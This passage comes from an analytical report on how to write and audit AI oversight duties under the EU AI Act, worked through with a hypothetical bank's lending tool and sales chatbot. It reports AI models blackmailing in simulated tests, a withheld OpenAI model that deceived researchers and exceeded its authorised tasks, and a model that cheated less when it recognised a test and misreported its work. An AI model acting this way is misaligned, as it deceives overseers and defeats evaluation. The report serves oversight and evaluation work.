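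Neither research group directly measured whether people's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, which is a separate element of Article 5. A bank could test this more directly by randomly assigning customers to the sales chatbot or a neutral one and then asking them the loan's total cost. If 80 per cent of the neutral chatbot's group answer correctly and only 50 per cent of the sales chatbot's group do, the sales chatbot has left people less informed. The bank could also compare how many in each group cancel during the EU withdrawal period for consumer credit agreements, although customers who still believe something false have no reason to cancel.

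Harm remains the largest gap in these measurements. Akbulut and colleagues point out that deliberately harming participants would be indefensible, so their participants risked only small sums. The conversations in these persuasion trials were also short, typically 9 to 14 minutes, whereas the damage Krook fears from chatbots builds up over months. When the 2026 team contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about opinions but less so about contracts, because a loan signed during such a conversation can run for ten years. To prove significant harm, an authority would have to use complaints, account records and medical evidence from real customers.

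### What a simulated threat shows

AI models have used blackmail in simulated workplace tests. This shows that a model can do so in at least one situation, but not how often it would in normal use, which also depends on how often similar situations arise.

Suppose a model makes a threat in half the runs of a test scenario, and a comparable situation arises once in ten million real conversations. A bank whose chatbot holds two million conversations a year should expect one threat every ten years. If the bank instead gives the model access to staff email and lets it work unsupervised, the situation may be much more common. Nobody has reliable figures for how often it arises in either case, so the threat rate from the test is of little use by itself.

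A simulation has no real victim, so a threat made in one is unlikely to break any law on threats. But if a provider has seen its model produce blackmail in a test and takes no precautions, it will find it hard to argue that a later threat against a customer was unforeseeable. The bank should search the messages its chatbot has sent to find out whether customers have received threats.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

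In September 2026, test results of this kind stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model reportedly tried to deceive the company's researchers.

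The evaluation of reporting compares the model's reports with the record, as an auditor might do with the bank's agent. OpenAI could base its release decision on the result because it only had to compare that result with its own standard, without proving that anyone had been harmed or even that the model meant to deceive.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also limits what outsiders can learn from the case, because it shows whether the new model is worse but not whether either model is good enough. Earlier the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* had called the predecessor "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". If that was true, Astra may have failed against a demanding standard, and a rival's weaker model might pass against an easier one. Still, the failure is more credible than a pass would have been, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over it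 and a company has little reason to invent a result that costs it money.

### Four objections to these tests

The most common objection is that the scenarios are artificial. Prompts written to provoke lies will elicit more of them than customers' prompts do, and simulated users can also distort results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with an AI, the share of manipulative replies from the model told to manipulate rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent.

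Artificial benchmarks are useful for comparing models, much as crash tests are useful for comparing cars. Few drivers hit a concrete barrier at exactly the test speed, but every car undergoes the same test, so the results show which ones protect their passengers better. This doesn't justify quoting a benchmark score as a rate of misconduct, because car safety researchers can check their tests against accident records and chatbot researchers mostly have no equivalent. The bank could partly fill the gap by putting real customers' past questions, with personal details removed, to each new version of its chatbot.

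A second difficulty is that AI models do most of the grading. On 150 examples, the MASK judge led to the same result as manual labels 86.4 per cent of the time. DeepMind's grader agreed with experts on 94.8 per cent of clear cases, but with human raters on only 57.3 per cent of cases chosen for their difficulty. Graders may also favour models from their own family. In DarkBench, Google's Gemini rated replies from Gemini models as less biased towards Google than the other two graders did.

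Mistakes in grading matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the grader catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 59 replies, of which only 9 are manipulative. If h is the share of manipulative replies that the grader catches, f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, and q the share it flags overall, the true share is

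(q − f) / (h − f)

With q at 5.85 per cent, this gives the correct answer of 1 per cent. But the correction depends heavily on f. An auditor who believed that f was 4 per cent instead of 5 would calculate a share of just over 2 per cent, about twice the true one. So the auditor needs a large sample of harmless replies that people have labelled to estimate f precisely.

The best defence of AI graders is that people aren't clearly better. In a small check on difficult cases, DeepMind's experts agreed slightly more with the AI grader than with lay raters, although agreement was poor in both comparisons. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanation at first led peralice to think the grader was faulty, but peralice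 then looked more closely and found that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code.

The most serious objection is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, so a good score may describe only how it behaves when tested. peralice added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task. But they are consistent with the o3 experiment, in which the model kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

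One way to check whether a model behaves differently when tested is to run the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. This catches a model that reacts to an explicit announcement, but not one that recognises both versions as tests. Evidence from ordinary use is better because it contains fewer signs of a test. It also helps to treat passes and failures differently. A lie still counts as a failure even if the model may have known it was being checked. A pass deserves less confidence because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, and because a test without failures can still miss rare ones.

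Test results can become outdated when a model is updated. The 2025 persuasion trial included two versions of GPT-4o. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, but the later version's share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. A bank that had tested the earlier version and received the later one through an automatic update would have had a more persuasive and less accurate chatbot under the same product name.

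Automated benchmarks are practical to repeat after each update. MASK has 1,000 public examples and a maintained version in the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a plan for one person to run it in a five-week project. Developers can train on the public examples, so the benchmark's creators keep another 500 back to detect this. A trial with 10,000 people is much harder to repeat every few weeks. In the DeepMind study, a change in the model's replies often did not signal a change in its effect on people, so the bank may not be able to rely on automated tests at each update to show when the human trial needs repeating.

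## Writing an obligation that can be checked

Tests for lying and manipulation produce percentages, but a percentage can show that a company broke a rule only if the rule specifies what the company had to achieve. An auditable obligation is a duty that specifies this clearly enough for an outsider to decide from evidence whether someone met it. To write one, the drafter has to settle seven points, which the table applies to a simple case, the bank's duty to keep the logs of its loan-scoring tool.

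| Part | What the drafter settles | Keeping logs at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | Who must act | The bank, for the logs it controls |
| Trigger | When the duty applies | Whenever the tool produces a score |
| Act or result | What they must do or achieve | Keep the log entry |
| Threshold | How much is enough | Six months |
| Evidence | What they must be able to show | The entries themselves, complete and readable |
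| Test and frequency | How someone checks, and how often | Once a year, an auditor asks for the entries from 20 random dates |
| Consequence | What follows a failure | The bank repairs the logging and reports the gap |

The duty-bearer, the required action and the six-month minimum in this column come from the AI Act, and the rest is illustrative. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software that looks for gaps in AI Act compliance, treats log retention as a fixed comparison between the period a company states and the legal minimum. Few checks are this simple. But a bank could state six months while its server deletes its logs after 90 days, so the auditor in the table asks to see old log entries rather than the policy.

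A rule that begins "AI must not" doesn't assign the duty to any person or company. The drafter should replace "AI" with the company that could prevent the breach, and then name one role inside it. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight by applying it to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers. Writing down their roles revealed a risk that each would leave problems to the other. At the bank, the duty could fall on the head of lending, who sets the staffing and can withdraw the tool.

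A duty can require an act, such as reviewing every refusal, or a result, such as catching 95 per cent of the wrong ones. Acts are easier to check, and the bank controls whether they happen, but staff can perform them without achieving anything. Results are harder to fake, but someone has to measure them, and the bank may miss the target for reasons beyond its control.

Thresholds need a justification. Draft EU rules on AI in the manufacture of medicines, known as Annex 22, would require a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a guest column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online. A company would therefore have to measure how well its staff did the job before. The bank could do this by having officers assess old applications without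 the tool. Such a rule prevents quality from falling, but it also allows any unfairness in the old process to continue.

How often to repeat a test depends on what may have changed. The checklist for AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework, as reproduced by the Future of Privacy Forum, allows reviews at fixed intervals, such as every two years, or after events such as a substantial modification. Software that changes monthly needs both kinds of review. On choosing whom to test, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would let auditors skip an audit when the risk looks low, but suggests that a policy could require some audits at random to give a minimum statistical guarantee. Without random selection, a department with tidy paperwork might never be tested.

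### Checklists, experiments and a middle way

The form of the test is the hardest choice because of the trade-off Langer and colleagues describe between easy checklists and resource-intensive experiments. An officer who has seen one slide on automation bias can satisfy a checklist item on awareness of it. Adding items doesn't solve the problem, because there is always another skill or working condition to ask about.

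Experiments need cases with a known right answer, but there may be none for fairness because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues add that one experiment is often not enough. For example, researchers may need several studies to learn which kind of explanation helps overseers.

A checklist can also include questions about test results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the usual items on training and documentation, but also a question on whether an institution regularly injects anomalies into the work and records how accurately and quickly staff respond. The checklist has no pass mark, so an institution can tick the box for anomalies even if its staff miss most of them. The EDPS describes it as an aid to self-assessment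 and not a formal compliance tool.

Under draft Annex 22, a medicines manufacturer could test a model less thoroughly if a person uses its output to make the decision. The manufacturer would then have to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), by researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden, attempts a more systematic middle way. It divides the Act's demands into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and links them to 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which checks procedures and documents, or a test, which measures how something behaves. Two auditors who use this mapping will look at roughly the same things, and anyone can see where evidence of results is missing.

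The mapping has no tests for human oversight. All seven activities under that heading are controls, and only 13 of the 66 activities overall are tests. For manual override, the auditor confirms that an operator can take control of the system at any time. The team applied the mapping to an AI system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles at Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. The override entry for that system states that engineers and operators can override its decisions and reclassify its labels during development. This shows that they can correct the system, but not how many of its wrong decisions they notice.

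The mapping does contain a suitable technique, but lists it under technical robustness. The technique is chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see whether a system copes. A seeded error applies the same idea to people: a known wrong output is inserted on purpose to see whether the overseer catches it. Buscemi and colleagues invite others to extend the mapping, so an auditor could add this test and stay consistent with its logic.

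### Five clauses for the loan-scoring tool

Suppose the bank has promised that "humans retain final control" over its lending, and that its tool recommends 240 refusals a day. The bank could replace the promise with five duties of its head of lending:

1. Authority: the officer who reviews a refusal can change it to an approval before the letter goes out, without anyone else's signature.
2. Time: officers have enough time to read each file.
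3. Error detection: officers catch seeded errors and leave correct outputs alone.
4. Reversal: the bank can undo a wrong refusal after the letter has gone out.
5. Stopping: staff can stop the tool quickly and continue lending without it.

The pass marks in the table are illustrations, and a regulator might well choose others.

| Duty | Evidence | Pass mark | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Software permissions; what happened after each override | Every officer can override a test case unaided; nobody undid any of 60 sampled overrides without a written reason | Leave the permission in place but make officers afraid to use it |
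| Time | Staff rotas; number of refusals | At least five minutes of officer time per refusal, every working day | List people who spend the day on other work |
| Error detection | A sealed list of seeded errors and correct control cases; officers' responses | At most 4 of 181 seeded errors missed in six months; wrongful reversals below the break-even rate | Seed errors that are easy to spot |
| Reversal | Dates of complaint and new decision; second officer's name; corrected file | A different officer decides within five working days in all 60 sampled cases | Make it hard to complain |
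| Stopping | Timed log of an unannounced drill, twice a year | No new scores after ten minutes; no refusals by default; a full day of lending by hand | Hold the drill on a quiet morning with an engineer standing by |

The bank can fail on authority even if every permission is in order. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that preceded the guidelines announced in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), reports that staff at Poland's public employment services rarely went against an algorithm introduced there. A handbook said that the system recorded any change staff made. One employee recalled that a trainer warned them not to correct the algorithm's profiles, because the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves.

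The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log overrides with reasons (*Human review*). The log is useful evidence, but if only the officers who disagree with the tool have to write anything, officers have an incentive to agree. The bank could correct this by also requiring reasons of the same length for a random sample of agreements.

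The auditor also needs to check what happened after an override, since a manager can restore the refusals the next morning without changing any permissions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control, and recommends checking whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. Bauer reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

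The bank's time clause uses the figure of five minutes per refusal from its supplier's design. The Dutch authority thinks there is no ideal figure, and suggests testing the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long they need. Three officers working seven hours each have 5 minutes 15 seconds for each of the 240 refusals. If one is ill, the other two have only 3 minutes 30 seconds, and the bank must hold back some letters or breach the clause that day. The clause covers the time available rather than the time spent, because a minimum time per file would encourage officers to leave files open while they answered email. Under the EDPS's checklist, operators should do nothing else while they oversee the system, which closes the loophole in the table.

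Data protection authorities already recommend seeded errors. The ICO and the Dutch authority call the practice mystery shopping, and the EDPS wants it only where it does not affect individuals. The bank can meet that condition by inventing applicants, so that no real person receives a wrong refusal. The files have to be convincing, since officers will soon notice applicants with no credit agency records. Someone outside the lending department should choose the errors and base them on mistakes the tool has made before, such as treating a yearly income as a monthly one.

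The control cases show how often officers reverse correct outputs. The break-even formula from the evidence on human overseers gives the highest acceptable rate of such reversals. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, similarly pairs known flaws with matched flaw-free cases.

Seeded errors can only test for mistakes that are visible in a single file. Bhandari describes a European pharmaceutical company whose AI tool classified manufacturing problems by risk. Quality staff approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had always rated one site's problems as medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The bank should therefore also compare refusals by branch and by type of applicant.

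It could also track real mistakes discovered later and how long they took to find, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for the output of AI used in research. In lending, this record will be incomplete because a reliable applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay.

Meeting the reversal clause doesn't make up for failing the others. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which a person can request after an automated decision. A bank that corrects mistakes promptly has not shown that its officers took part in the original decisions. The bank also needs a way to reopen many cases at once, because the ICO wants a process for overturning decisions if, for example, a reviewer turns out to be rogue.

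*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases, because people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will harm them. A bank that receives three complaints a year can handle all of them on time even if many other customers don't know how to complain. The paper recommends testing whether the process is accessible. An auditor could give the bank's refusal letter to 20 volunteers and count how many manage to lodge a complaint using only the letter.

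The ten-minute limit in the stop drill is based on how fast the tool works. At 240 refusals in seven hours, it produces about six in ten minutes, and staff can easily hold back six letters. A payments system would need a much shorter limit. The auditor should choose the day and check the outgoing post as well as the screen, because a stop button may freeze the display while another program keeps sending letters. The drill shows that staff can stop the tool but not whether they would dare to, which is why the EDPS's checklist includes formal "stop-the-line" authority without risk of reprisal.

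The bank also has to decide in advance what it will do if officers fail the test. If they miss five or more seeded errors, for instance, it could assess applications by hand until they pass a repeat test, and re-examine a sample of the applications refused since the last test they passed. These consequences should fall on the bank, not on individual officers. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. A test with seeded errors could also have the opposite effect, because officers who fear being blamed for a missed error are safest overriding the algorithm whenever they are in doubt.

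### Why the override rate is not enough

Counting how often officers override the tool would take much less work. The EDPS lists override frequency among its possible indicators, and the Dutch authority calls it a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. But a low rate by itself doesn't show how good the review is. In the table, officers at each of three banks review 1,000 outputs and override 20.

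| Bank | Tool's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 100 | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 19 | 28 |

All three banks would report an override rate of 2 per cent. Review removes most errors at bank A, removes hardly any at bank B, and nearly triples them at bank C. To tell the banks apart, an auditor has to know how often the tool is wrong and which outputs the officers changed.

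An override rate of zero is more suspicious, but still not conclusive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This holds only when there are enough cases to include several errors, as in the earlier example of the official who always agreed with the score.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that a high override rate is no better as evidence, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly should not be in use. Changes in the rate are more informative. If overrides fall from 4 to 1 per cent after an update, either the tool has improved or the officers have stopped checking, and seeded errors can show which.

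### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose officers miss a share m of wrong outputs. If the bank seeds n errors, and missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another, the probability that officers miss none of them is

(1 − m)^n

A perfect score is therefore possible even if m is well above zero. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5 per cent:

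(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect score would occur less than one time in 20. After 20 seeded errors without a miss, the officers could still be missing about 14 per cent of errors (the approximation gives 15). Showing a miss rate under 5 per cent requires 59 seeded errors without a miss (the approximation gives 60), because 0.95 to the power of 59 is 0.0485, just below the 0.05 limit, while 0.95 to the power of 58 is 0.051.

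A test with 59 errors and no permitted misses protects applicants, but a team that misses only 2 per cent of errors would fail it seven times in ten. The bank can make the test fairer to good officers by seeding more errors and allowing a few misses. In every row of the next table, a team that misses 5 per cent has at most a one in 20 chance of passing.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance that a team missing 2% passes |
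|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

The bank's clause uses the last row, which means fewer than two seeded errors per working day. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many teams would still fail. A 5 per cent limit is probably realistic only for errors that are obvious from the file, such as a payslip that contradicts the income on the screen. For subtler errors, the bank might aim for a miss rate below 20 per cent, which a test with 59 seeded errors can demonstrate even if officers miss six.

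The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If one officer warns the others that a test is under way, 59 answers may provide little more information than one. If every seeded error is a wrong income, the result applies only to that kind of error.

For the same reason, a sample should not be a fixed percentage. Certainty depends mainly on the number of entries someone examines, and hardly at all on the percentage. The EDPS gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. At a branch with 100 refusals, that is ten entries, and if all ten are in order, about a quarter of the branch's entries could still be faulty. At a bank with 30,000 refusals, it is 3,000 entries, and if all of them are in order, at most about 0.1 per cent of the bank's entries are likely to be faulty.

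### "Must not deceive" at a million conversations a day

Suppose a provider tests its chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no deception. The upper limit on the rate of deception is then 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot holds a million conversations a day, it could still deceive about 300 people in that time. This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test. If either assumption is wrong, the true number could be much higher.

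To lower the limit to one deception a day, the provider would need three million tests without a failure, and it would have to start again after any update that might affect the result. If the grader detects only 80 per cent of deceptive answers, the limit after 10,000 clean tests rises from 300 a day to 375.

No feasible number of tests can show that a widely used chatbot never deceives anyone. A drafter can instead set a maximum rate of deception and require the provider to act when a deception is discovered. The provider might have to show that the rate is below 0.03 per cent before each release, check a random sample of real conversations every week, and send a correction within five days to everyone who received a false statement.

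Some statements can be checked without sampling conversations. The bank can compare every price its chatbot quotes with its own price list. This would catch a false claim that early repayment is free, but not the claim about the lowest monthly payment in town, which is true but misleading.

### Rewriting a ban on manipulation

The same process can apply to the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. The table uses the example of the bank's sales chatbot, which showed customers a countdown for an offer that did not expire.

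| Part | The bank's version |
|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | The head of retail banking |
| Trigger | Any conversation in which the chatbot offers a loan |
| Act or result | The chatbot gives no false deadlines; customers understand what the loan costs |
| Threshold | No false deadlines; the share of customers who know the total cost is at most 5 percentage points lower than with a neutral chatbot |
| Evidence | Conversation logs; actual expiry dates; customers' answers |
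| Test and frequency | A comparison of every stated deadline with the real one; a randomised trial every six months and after major updates |
| Consequence | The bank withdraws the feature and lets affected customers cancel free of charge |

The deadlines are almost as easy to check as how long the bank keeps its logs. The trial takes more effort but is feasible. If about 80 per cent of customers know the total cost whichever chatbot they use, roughly 350 customers in each group are enough to rule out a gap of more than 5 percentage points.

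Manipulation is wrong because it damages a person's ability to decide for themselves, and that damage is hard to measure. Suppose the chatbot truthfully and repeatedly tells an anxious customer what could happen to his family if he had no savings in an emergency. He signs and can state the total cost to the cent, so he passes the test of understanding. But he may have signed because he was too frightened to think. Neither a survey nor a count of cancellations would show whether he was manipulated, because people often don't notice manipulation and also regret choices they made freely.

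The bank can look for significant harm in missed payments and rising debts, but account records don't show whether a decision was the customer's own.

A rule against manipulating customers is easier to check if it lists recognisable techniques, such as false deadlines, invented shortages and pleading when a customer tries to leave. The list will always be incomplete, and a model that learns from sales figures may find techniques that aren't on it, so the rule also needs a general clause that people apply by reading sampled conversations. The auditor can measure how often two trained readers agree. If they agree on only 60 per cent of the difficult conversations, a finding that 3 per cent of all conversations were manipulative is very uncertain, and the audit report should make that clear.

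### Whether thresholds replace the principle

Critics can object that a threshold encourages companies to do only the minimum. If the bank passes with four missed errors, it has no reason to prevent the fourth. Officers will learn to recognise the kinds of mistake that turn up in tests, and managers will spend money on whatever the auditor counts. After a few years, staff may think that "final control" only means spending five minutes on each file and running a stop drill in March. The Dutch authority has a related worry, that many detailed questions about human intervention can mask a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical in itself.

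The objection is correct about the incentive, but it compares the clauses with what a bank would do if it took the principle seriously. A bank that wants to do the minimum can satisfy the bare principle with no effort, whereas a threshold requires at least some. The drafter can also make gaming harder by changing the seeded errors each time and basing them on recent mistakes.

The principle should stay in force beside the clauses, so that a bank must meet the clauses but can't treat that as proof that it complied with the principle. An auditor who finds that officers meet every threshold but never question the tool should be able to report this, with reasons. Companies will complain, with some justification, that they can't know in advance what such an auditor will object to. To address this, the authority could fine companies only for breaching the clauses, and use auditors' findings under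 the principle to revise the clauses.

The objection remains strong where the principle protects something that no clause covers. The Dutch authority gives the example of a civil servant with a social work background who might once have assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home. Now both sides have to rely on an online form. A lender could make the same change and still meet the clauses on authority, time, error detection, reversal and stopping.

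## Who does the checking and what an audit proves

The five duties drafted for the bank protect applicants only if someone can see the evidence and is free to report a failure. The table lists possible checkers, roughly from least to most independent.

| Who checks | Who chooses them | What they examine | What they can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Nobody outside the company | Its own product and documents | Fix the product or not sell it |
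| A certifier of management systems | The company, which pays | Policies, responsibilities and procedures | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| A notified body | The provider, which pays | Quality management and technical documentation | Refuse a certificate that the provider needs to sell |
| An outside evaluator | Usually the developer | Whatever the agreement allows | Publish, within the agreement |
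| A regulator | The law | Whatever its powers cover | Order changes, withdraw the product, impose a fine |

The order is approximate. The provider pays the notified body, but the body has legal duties and a public authority supervises it. An outside evaluator may receive no money from the company yet depend on it for every document.

### Most providers assess themselves

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. Under Article 43, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated version, providers in seven of them assess their own systems by "internal control", without a notified body. The seven include lending, hiring, education and policing.

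The bank's supplier would first check that its quality management system meets Article 17. It would then compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on oversight, and check that its development process and its plans for monitoring the tool match the documentation. If satisfied, it would sign a declaration of conformity, register the tool in an EU database and add the CE marking. Signing makes the supplier responsible for compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

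In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider of face recognition may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. There is no harmonised standard on human oversight yet. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A certificate lasts at most four years. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own legislation. Since July 2026, the Act has made clear that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to involve an outside body.

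Self-assessment is practical because the supplier knows its tool best and there may be too few notified bodies to examine every system. But the supplier also has a reason to pass its own tool, because it loses the sale if the tool fails. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will struggle to judge how well self-assessment prevents harm unless someone independently tests a sample of self-assessed systems.

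Conformity assessment also does not cover the bank. The supplier assesses whether people can oversee the tool, but before the bank starts using it, no outsider has to check whether the bank's officers have the competence and time to do so.

### What a management certificate covers

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, such as how competent their auditors must be and how long an audit should take. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, which requires an initial audit in two stages. The first mainly covers documents and readiness, and the second covers practice. The certifier returns at least once a year, and the company needs recertification after three years. Certifiers may not advise clients on setting up their management systems.

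These rules make it more likely that a competent person has examined the company, but the audit still doesn't test the product. At the bank's supplier, the auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for testing the override function and that engineers followed it in three sampled projects. The certificate also covers only its stated scope, so a company may hold one for its Berlin development office while another office builds the scoring tool.

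EN 18286 serves a different purpose, which is to support the quality management system that Article 17 requires of every provider of high-risk AI. The October 2025 draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. The draft recognises internal audits as well as second- and third-party audits, so a company can truthfully say it has "audited" its system when its own staff did the work.

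The same draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. If the supplier planned to give every customer a training manual and did so, that activity counts as effective, even if overseers still miss half the errors. Gaube and colleagues' definition is much more demanding because it requires oversight to reduce harm.

The legal benefit of EN 18286 is also uncertain. Article 40 applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17, which the standard is meant to support, is in Section 3. The amended paragraph on requests for standards mentions both sections, so the legislators probably wanted the presumption to cover both, but a court may have to decide.

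### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants who give opinions on subjects other than financial statements often use an international standard called ISAE 3000, which distinguishes two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks questions, reads documents and looks for anything odd, then concludes that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the company's claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all material respects, which gives a high level of assurance but not certainty.

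Suppose the bank claims that an officer reviews every refusal before the letter goes out. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the head of lending, read the policy and look at ten log entries. For reasonable assurance, she would also check that the log is complete, draw a much larger random sample and compare the time of each review with the time on the letter. Either engagement can end in a clean report, which the bank could advertise as "independently assured". ISAE 3000 sets no sample sizes, so a reader needs to know what the auditor did as well as which level she reports.

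Any such opinion covers only a specific version, period and scope. An auditor might conclude that, from January to June 2028, officers at the bank's German branches met the five clauses for consumer loans while using version 4.2 of the tool. That opinion would not cover business loans. If the bank installs version 4.3 in July, the tool's errors may become rarer and harder to spot, and the officers' earlier results may no longer apply. Those results could also stop applying if the team changes or its workload doubles, even if the software stays the same.

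Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of the most powerful models, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while the developer is still training the models or using them internally. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face began at one of these earlier stages, so even a sound audit opinion on the released model would not have covered it.

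### Evaluators inside the AI laboratories

Partly for this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside researchers work inside their companies. In September 2026, both chief executives promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic gave employee-level access first to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data or model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

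OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

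The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can have removed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Information in set categories | No company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
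| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. The company replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

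Under Apollo's rule on conversations, if an officer at the bank told an auditor privately that managers punish overrides, the auditor could publish this only if the bank confirmed it or other evidence proved it. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

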